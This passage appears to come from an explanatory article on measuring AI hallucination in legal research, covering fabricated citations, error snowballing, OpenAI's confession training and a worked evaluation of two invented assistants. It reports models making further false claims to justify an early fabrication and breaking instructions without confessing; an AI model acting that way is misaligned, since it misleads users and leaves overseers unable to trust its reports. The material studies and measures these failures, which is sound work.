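All these models are old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the tests with current ones. The closest recent evidence is the *CiteAudit* comparison, in which GPT-5.2 checked references that other people had supplied and wrongly flagged almost half of the correct real-world ones. Self-review is an easy way to choose which references to check first, but it can't show that a reference is safe to file.

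### How an early fabrication spreads

Suppose an AI agent is preparing a brief. It lists five cases, one of them invented, then summarises each ruling, builds an argument on the summaries and checks the brief against its notes. The check passes because the notes contain the same invented case. The summary and argument also make that case look better supported than it did at the start.

A model can commit to an early mistake and then make further false claims to justify it, including claims it can recognise as false when asked separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this snowballing. In HalluHard, some wrong references from a model's first answer also reappeared in later turns.

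Past errors can also make unrelated new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this in long tasks of simple steps. Telling models to verify their own work did not fully solve the problem. Removing older turns from the conversation helped, but that only works when later steps don't need the earlier ones. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same weakness, but switching on a reasoning mode removed it.

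Reasoning is less likely to help with an invented case in the agent's notes, because nothing in the notes shows that the case is invented. The safest time to look up an identifier is when it first enters the task, before anything depends on it. The agent should save the registry's record rather than its own description. Any later check should start in a new conversation, without the agent's earlier reasoning. A tester can measure the risk by planting a fabricated citation in an early file and recording whether it reaches the final document.

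### Asking for a separate account of errors

A user can ask the model to report what may be wrong with its answer instead of challenging the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to do this. After the main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer.

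In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong, and it then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement. A fabricated citation is a similar failure because it also has the right form and the wrong contents.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, that is a share of all cases, so the share of failures it didn't confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

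The method has an important weakness for identifiers, because a model that can't tell an invented page number from a real one can't confess to inventing it. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* adds that a report of no problems is as hard to verify as the original answer.

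Confessions should work better for questions about what the model did. If a firm instructs a system to cite only cases it has opened, the system can report whether it opened them, and the firm can compare the report with the search log. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The results come from a specially trained model, so they don't show that an ordinary chatbot would be as honest if asked to list its mistakes.

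## How would a professional team run the whole evaluation?

A professional team would test each product on several hundred questions from its own work, look up every citation and repeat the questions on different days. It would then choose a product based on the harm its errors could cause as well as its accuracy. In this invented example, a law firm is choosing between two research assistants, Alder and Birch. The firm tests the finished products with their search tools switched on, as Magesh and colleagues did with commercial legal tools, because a score for the underlying model may not hold once a vendor has added its own database.

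### The test questions

The firm's lawyers write 300 questions based on closed matters:

| Kind | Number | Example | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 150 (50%) | The leading case on when a landlord may keep a deposit | Most real work is like this, and it shows how many useful answers caution costs |
| Obscure | 60 (20%) | A little-cited trial court ruling on a lease clause | Models fabricate most on rare material |
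| Unanswerable | 45 (15%) | A case supporting an argument that no court has accepted | Rare in practice, but a handful of questions would measure nothing |
| Disputed | 45 (15%) | A point on which appeals courts are split | The same |

With 45 questions, the firm can measure a rate of around 60% to within about 14 percentage points either way. With 10 questions, the margin would be about 30 points. Ninety of the ordinary questions also serve as controls for the unanswerable and disputed ones.

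Half of this set is difficult, a far higher share than the firm's lawyers meet in practice. They review a sample of past research requests and estimate that 90% were ordinary, 6% obscure, 1% unanswerable and 3% disputed. The firm will need those figures at the end to turn the test results into a forecast for real work.

Two lawyers agree on the correct answer to each question, and its source, before anyone sees the assistants' responses. Each question includes the date for which the answer must be correct. About 50 questions concern decisions from the last three months, which are probably too recent to be in the models' training data. An assistant that does much worse on those questions may be relying on memory when it should be searching.

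The firm never publishes the questions, since anything on the public web can end up in training data. An assistant may still have seen the court decisions, which is fine, but it can't have memorised the firm's questions and answers. Running the test reveals the questions to the vendor, so the contract should forbid training on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. It is easier for a law firm to write some new questions before each retest.

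### What 300 clean citations prove

The firm also has each assistant write 20 memos, which contain about 300 citations in total. If a paralegal looks up all 300 of one assistant's citations and finds no fabrications, the true fabrication rate could still be about 1%.

If a share p of the assistant's citations are fabricated, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time is:

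p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If n results contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but a brief may contain 30 citations. The chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. Finding even one or two fabrications in the sample makes the picture considerably worse:

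| Fabrications found in 300 | Highest plausible rate per citation | Chance of at least one in a 30-citation brief at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 38% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 47% |

To be confident that fewer than 5% of its 30-citation briefs contain a fabrication, the firm would need to check about 1,750 citations in a row without finding one. Few firms will check that many for a purchasing decision. Finding no fabrications in 300 citations is a reason to prefer an assistant, but the firm would still need to check its work.

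All of this assumes that fabrications occur independently, which is rarely true. An assistant that misunderstands a topic may invent five cases in one memo and none in the next ten.

Suppose an assistant writes 100 briefs with 30 citations each, and 30 of the 3,000 citations are fabricated. If the fabrications are scattered at random, about 26 briefs will contain at least one. If they are concentrated ten to a brief, only three will. The rate per citation is 1% in both cases, but a partner who has to withdraw briefs cares how many are affected, so the firm should report both the rate per citation and the number of affected briefs.

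Clustering also makes a result of zero fabrications weaker evidence. In the extreme case where each memo's citations are either all real or all fabricated, the 300 citations amount to only 20 independent observations. Finding no bad memos among 20 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

### Running each question more than once

An assistant can answer the same question correctly on one day and wrongly on the next. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, therefore reports both accuracy, the share of all runs that were right, and consistency, the share of questions the model got right in all ten runs.

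Suppose one assistant answers each question correctly in eight runs out of ten, while another always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always fails the rest. Both are 80% accurate, but their consistency, the share of questions answered correctly in every run, is 0% for the first and 80% for the second. A lawyer who asks again will often expose an error by the first assistant, but never one by the second.

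*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to easy questions. The Google DeepMind benchmark, released on November 24, 2026, has 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and all five scored 100% when the test gave credit for one success in several tries. They averaged 85.8% when they had to get every variant right in every run. The highest score under that rule was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

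The drop would have been larger if the errors had been independent. With four variants and four runs of each, a model must give 16 right answers to pass a family. A model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of families if its errors were independent. The five models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in particular families.

A law firm can use the method, but these percentages don't apply to legal research. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it.

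Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks to look for changes over time for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026). Its staff annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. One of the five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

Many answers were reliable, but a handful clearly failed on consistency, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The report can't give a useful failure rate from so few failures on 22 questions. More importantly for lawyers, it found that several chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such a chatbot may make the same mistake if asked again the next day.

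*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tests on leading models each day from August 17 to 31, 2026. Scores moved enough to change the rankings, and the top three models often swapped places. With so few tests, a single answer moves a score by about a percentage point, so close rivals can swap places by chance even when the models haven't changed.

The benefit of repeating a test seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), three runs of one system for diagnosing faults scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a comparison based on one run could easily have picked the wrong winner. The share of cases that a system solved in some runs but not others was 32% to 36% with the weaker of two models and only 7% or 8% with the stronger. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), by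 contrast, no model's score moved by more than 1.6 points over five runs, and the ranking never changed.

A system's overall accuracy can stay about the same even when its individual answers change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions for 13 models without changing the meaning. Up to about 23% of individual answers switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy usually changed only modestly because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

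The law firm asks each question four times on different days, rewording it in two of the runs. An error that occurs in a fifth of runs has a 59% chance of appearing at least once in four. Four answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so running 300 questions four times provides less evidence than asking 1,200 separate questions. Google DeepMind's researchers handled this by keeping each family together when they calculated margins of error, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). The firm should do the same with the four runs of each question.

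### Grading a finished memo

The legal AI company Harvey built its Legal Agent Benchmark to test whether an assistant can produce a document that a lawyer could use, which short questions don't show. LawNext (2026) describes a fictional example in which an AI agent reviews the contracts of a company being sold for $458 million and drafts a memo for the deal team and board. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria on the grading sheet, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

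This standard is hard to meet. If the criteria were independent, an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one would meet all 57 about 5% of the time. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives the July results of Artificial Analysis' own version of the test, in which the leading model met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed 14.2% of the tasks.

That version had no separate check for invented content. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds one, which compares the work with the task's source documents. Three AI judges grade each of 120 private tasks. One material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero, while minor ones don't affect it. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly influenced which documents lawyers preferred.

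| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (high) | 92.5% | 0.03 | 13.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 but came tenth. A firm that looked only at the share of criteria met would have chosen it, even though it averages more than one seriously misleading invention per document.

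The case for the zero rule is that good work elsewhere in a memo doesn't make an invented case safe to file. But the rule is a blunt way to compare assistants. Here are four invented memos, with a graded score equal to the share of criteria met minus 1 for each material hallucination:

| Memo | LAB-AA v1.1 score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all 57 criteria, no hallucinations | 1 | 1.00 |
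| Meets all 57, one hallucination | 0 | 0.00 |
| Meets 50, no hallucinations | 0 | 0.88 |
| Meets 50, four hallucinations | 0 | −3.12 |

A lawyer could finish the third memo in an hour, whereas the fourth could do real damage, yet both score zero under the benchmark's rule. The rule is also less strict about hallucinations than it sounds, because a memo that misses a single criterion already scores zero, and even the best model misses at least one in most tasks. Hallucinations explain little of GPT-6.2 Astra's low score. It averages 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so the check can have lowered its score on at most about 3% of tasks.

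The weakness of graded penalties is that somebody has to choose the numbers. The zero rule suits deciding whether a memo can go out without review. A graded penalty based on the firm's costs is better for choosing between assistants whose work a lawyer will review anyway. The firm should also count the memos with at least one material hallucination, which requires no choice of penalty.

### Can an AI system do the grading?

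The firm needs to grade 2,400 answers, because two assistants each answer 300 questions four times. A program can look up the identifiers in the registries. Judging whether a source supports a claim requires reading both, and the firm can't afford to have lawyers read everything.

LAB-AA v1.1 averages the scores of three judges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to limit any bias towards models from a judge's own maker. Artificial Analysis reports that it found little such bias. But even when the judges' scores are similar, they may differ from the scores lawyers would give.

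Developers can also get AI judges to agree by rewriting their instructions. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1*, about a benchmark on long medical records, reports that the judges agreed on the easier questions but agreed on the harder ones only after small changes to the wording. This makes grading more repeatable, but only a comparison with human graders can show whether it also makes the grades more correct.

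The firm therefore has two lawyers separately grade 100 answers, with the products' names removed, and settle their differences. It then compares the AI grader with them:

| | AI grader accepts | AI grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers accept | 87 | 3 |
| Lawyers reject | 5 | 5 |

The grader agrees with the lawyers on 92% of the answers, but it misses half of the bad ones. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

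κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The lawyers accept 90% of the answers and the AI grader accepts 92%, so by chance they would both accept 82.8% and both reject 0.8%, agreeing on 83.6% in total. They actually agree on 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

A grader this weak shouldn't decide the result. The firm could use it to sort answers and have lawyers read everything it rejects, plus a large random sample of what it accepts. They should check each assistant's answers separately, because a grader that is more lenient towards one assistant's style could reverse the ranking.

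### The results

A good answer saves the firm's lawyers 10 minutes of searching, which counts as 1 point. Reviewers catch 98% of wrong answers and spend 40 minutes fixing each one. The other 2% reach a court or a client and take up about 50 hours each. A wrong answer therefore takes up about 100 minutes on average, which gives an error penalty of (100 − 10)/10, or 9 points, and a confidence threshold of 90%.

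In this table, an unanswerable question has no right answer, so the best response is to decline. An answer to a disputed question counts as right only if it states the conflict, the positions, the authorities and the governing rule. The rows on the four kinds of question use results from the first run.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary questions (150):** right / wrong / declined | 138 / 9 / 3 | 126 / 3 / 21 |
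| **Obscure (60):** right / wrong / declined | 36 / 21 / 3 | 27 / 6 / 27 |
| **Unanswerable (45):** wrong / declined | 27 / 18 | 9 / 36 |
| **Disputed (45):** right / wrong / incomplete | 18 / 18 / 9 | 27 / 9 / 9 |
| **Accuracy on all 300** | 64% | 60% |
| Ordinary questions right in all four runs | 108 (72%) | 117 (78%) |
| Right answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | 9 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Wrong answers corrected or withdrawn after a lookup request | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
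| Fabricated or misattached citations in memos | 9 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| Memos with at least one | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **Forecast per 1,000 real questions:** right / wrong / neither | 876 / 93 / 31 | 801 / 32 / 167 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 876 | 801 |
| **Score at the firm's penalty of 9** | **39** | **513** |
| Time saved per 1,000 questions | 6.5 hours | 85.5 hours |

The team makes the forecast by applying the test results to the firm's real mix of questions. Alder got 92% of ordinary questions right, 60% of obscure ones and 40% of disputed ones, so it should get 828 + 36 + 12 = 876 of every 1,000 real questions right.

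Birch is the better choice for this firm, although Alder is more accurate both on the test and in the forecast. Per 1,000 questions, Alder gives 75 more right answers than Birch but also 61 more wrong ones. Alder would be the better choice if the penalty per error were below 75/61, or about 1.2 points, which corresponds to an average of about 22 minutes lost per wrong answer.

If the firm had skipped the forecast and used the raw test results, the reversal point would have been 0.25 points, because the test contains so many of the difficult questions on which Alder does badly. That would have made Birch look like the right choice for almost any firm.

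The 22-minute reversal point is an estimate from 300 questions, and a standard calculation (Fieller's method, treating the two assistants' results as independent) gives a range of about 11 to 70 minutes. This firm's average time lost, 100 minutes, is above the whole range, so its choice is fairly safe. A firm that loses 40 minutes on average should test more ordinary questions before it decides, since they make up 90% of its work and account for most of the uncertainty. Alder would become the better choice if lawyers checked every answer immediately and brought the average time lost below the reversal point, but they would have to read the sources as well as look up the citations.
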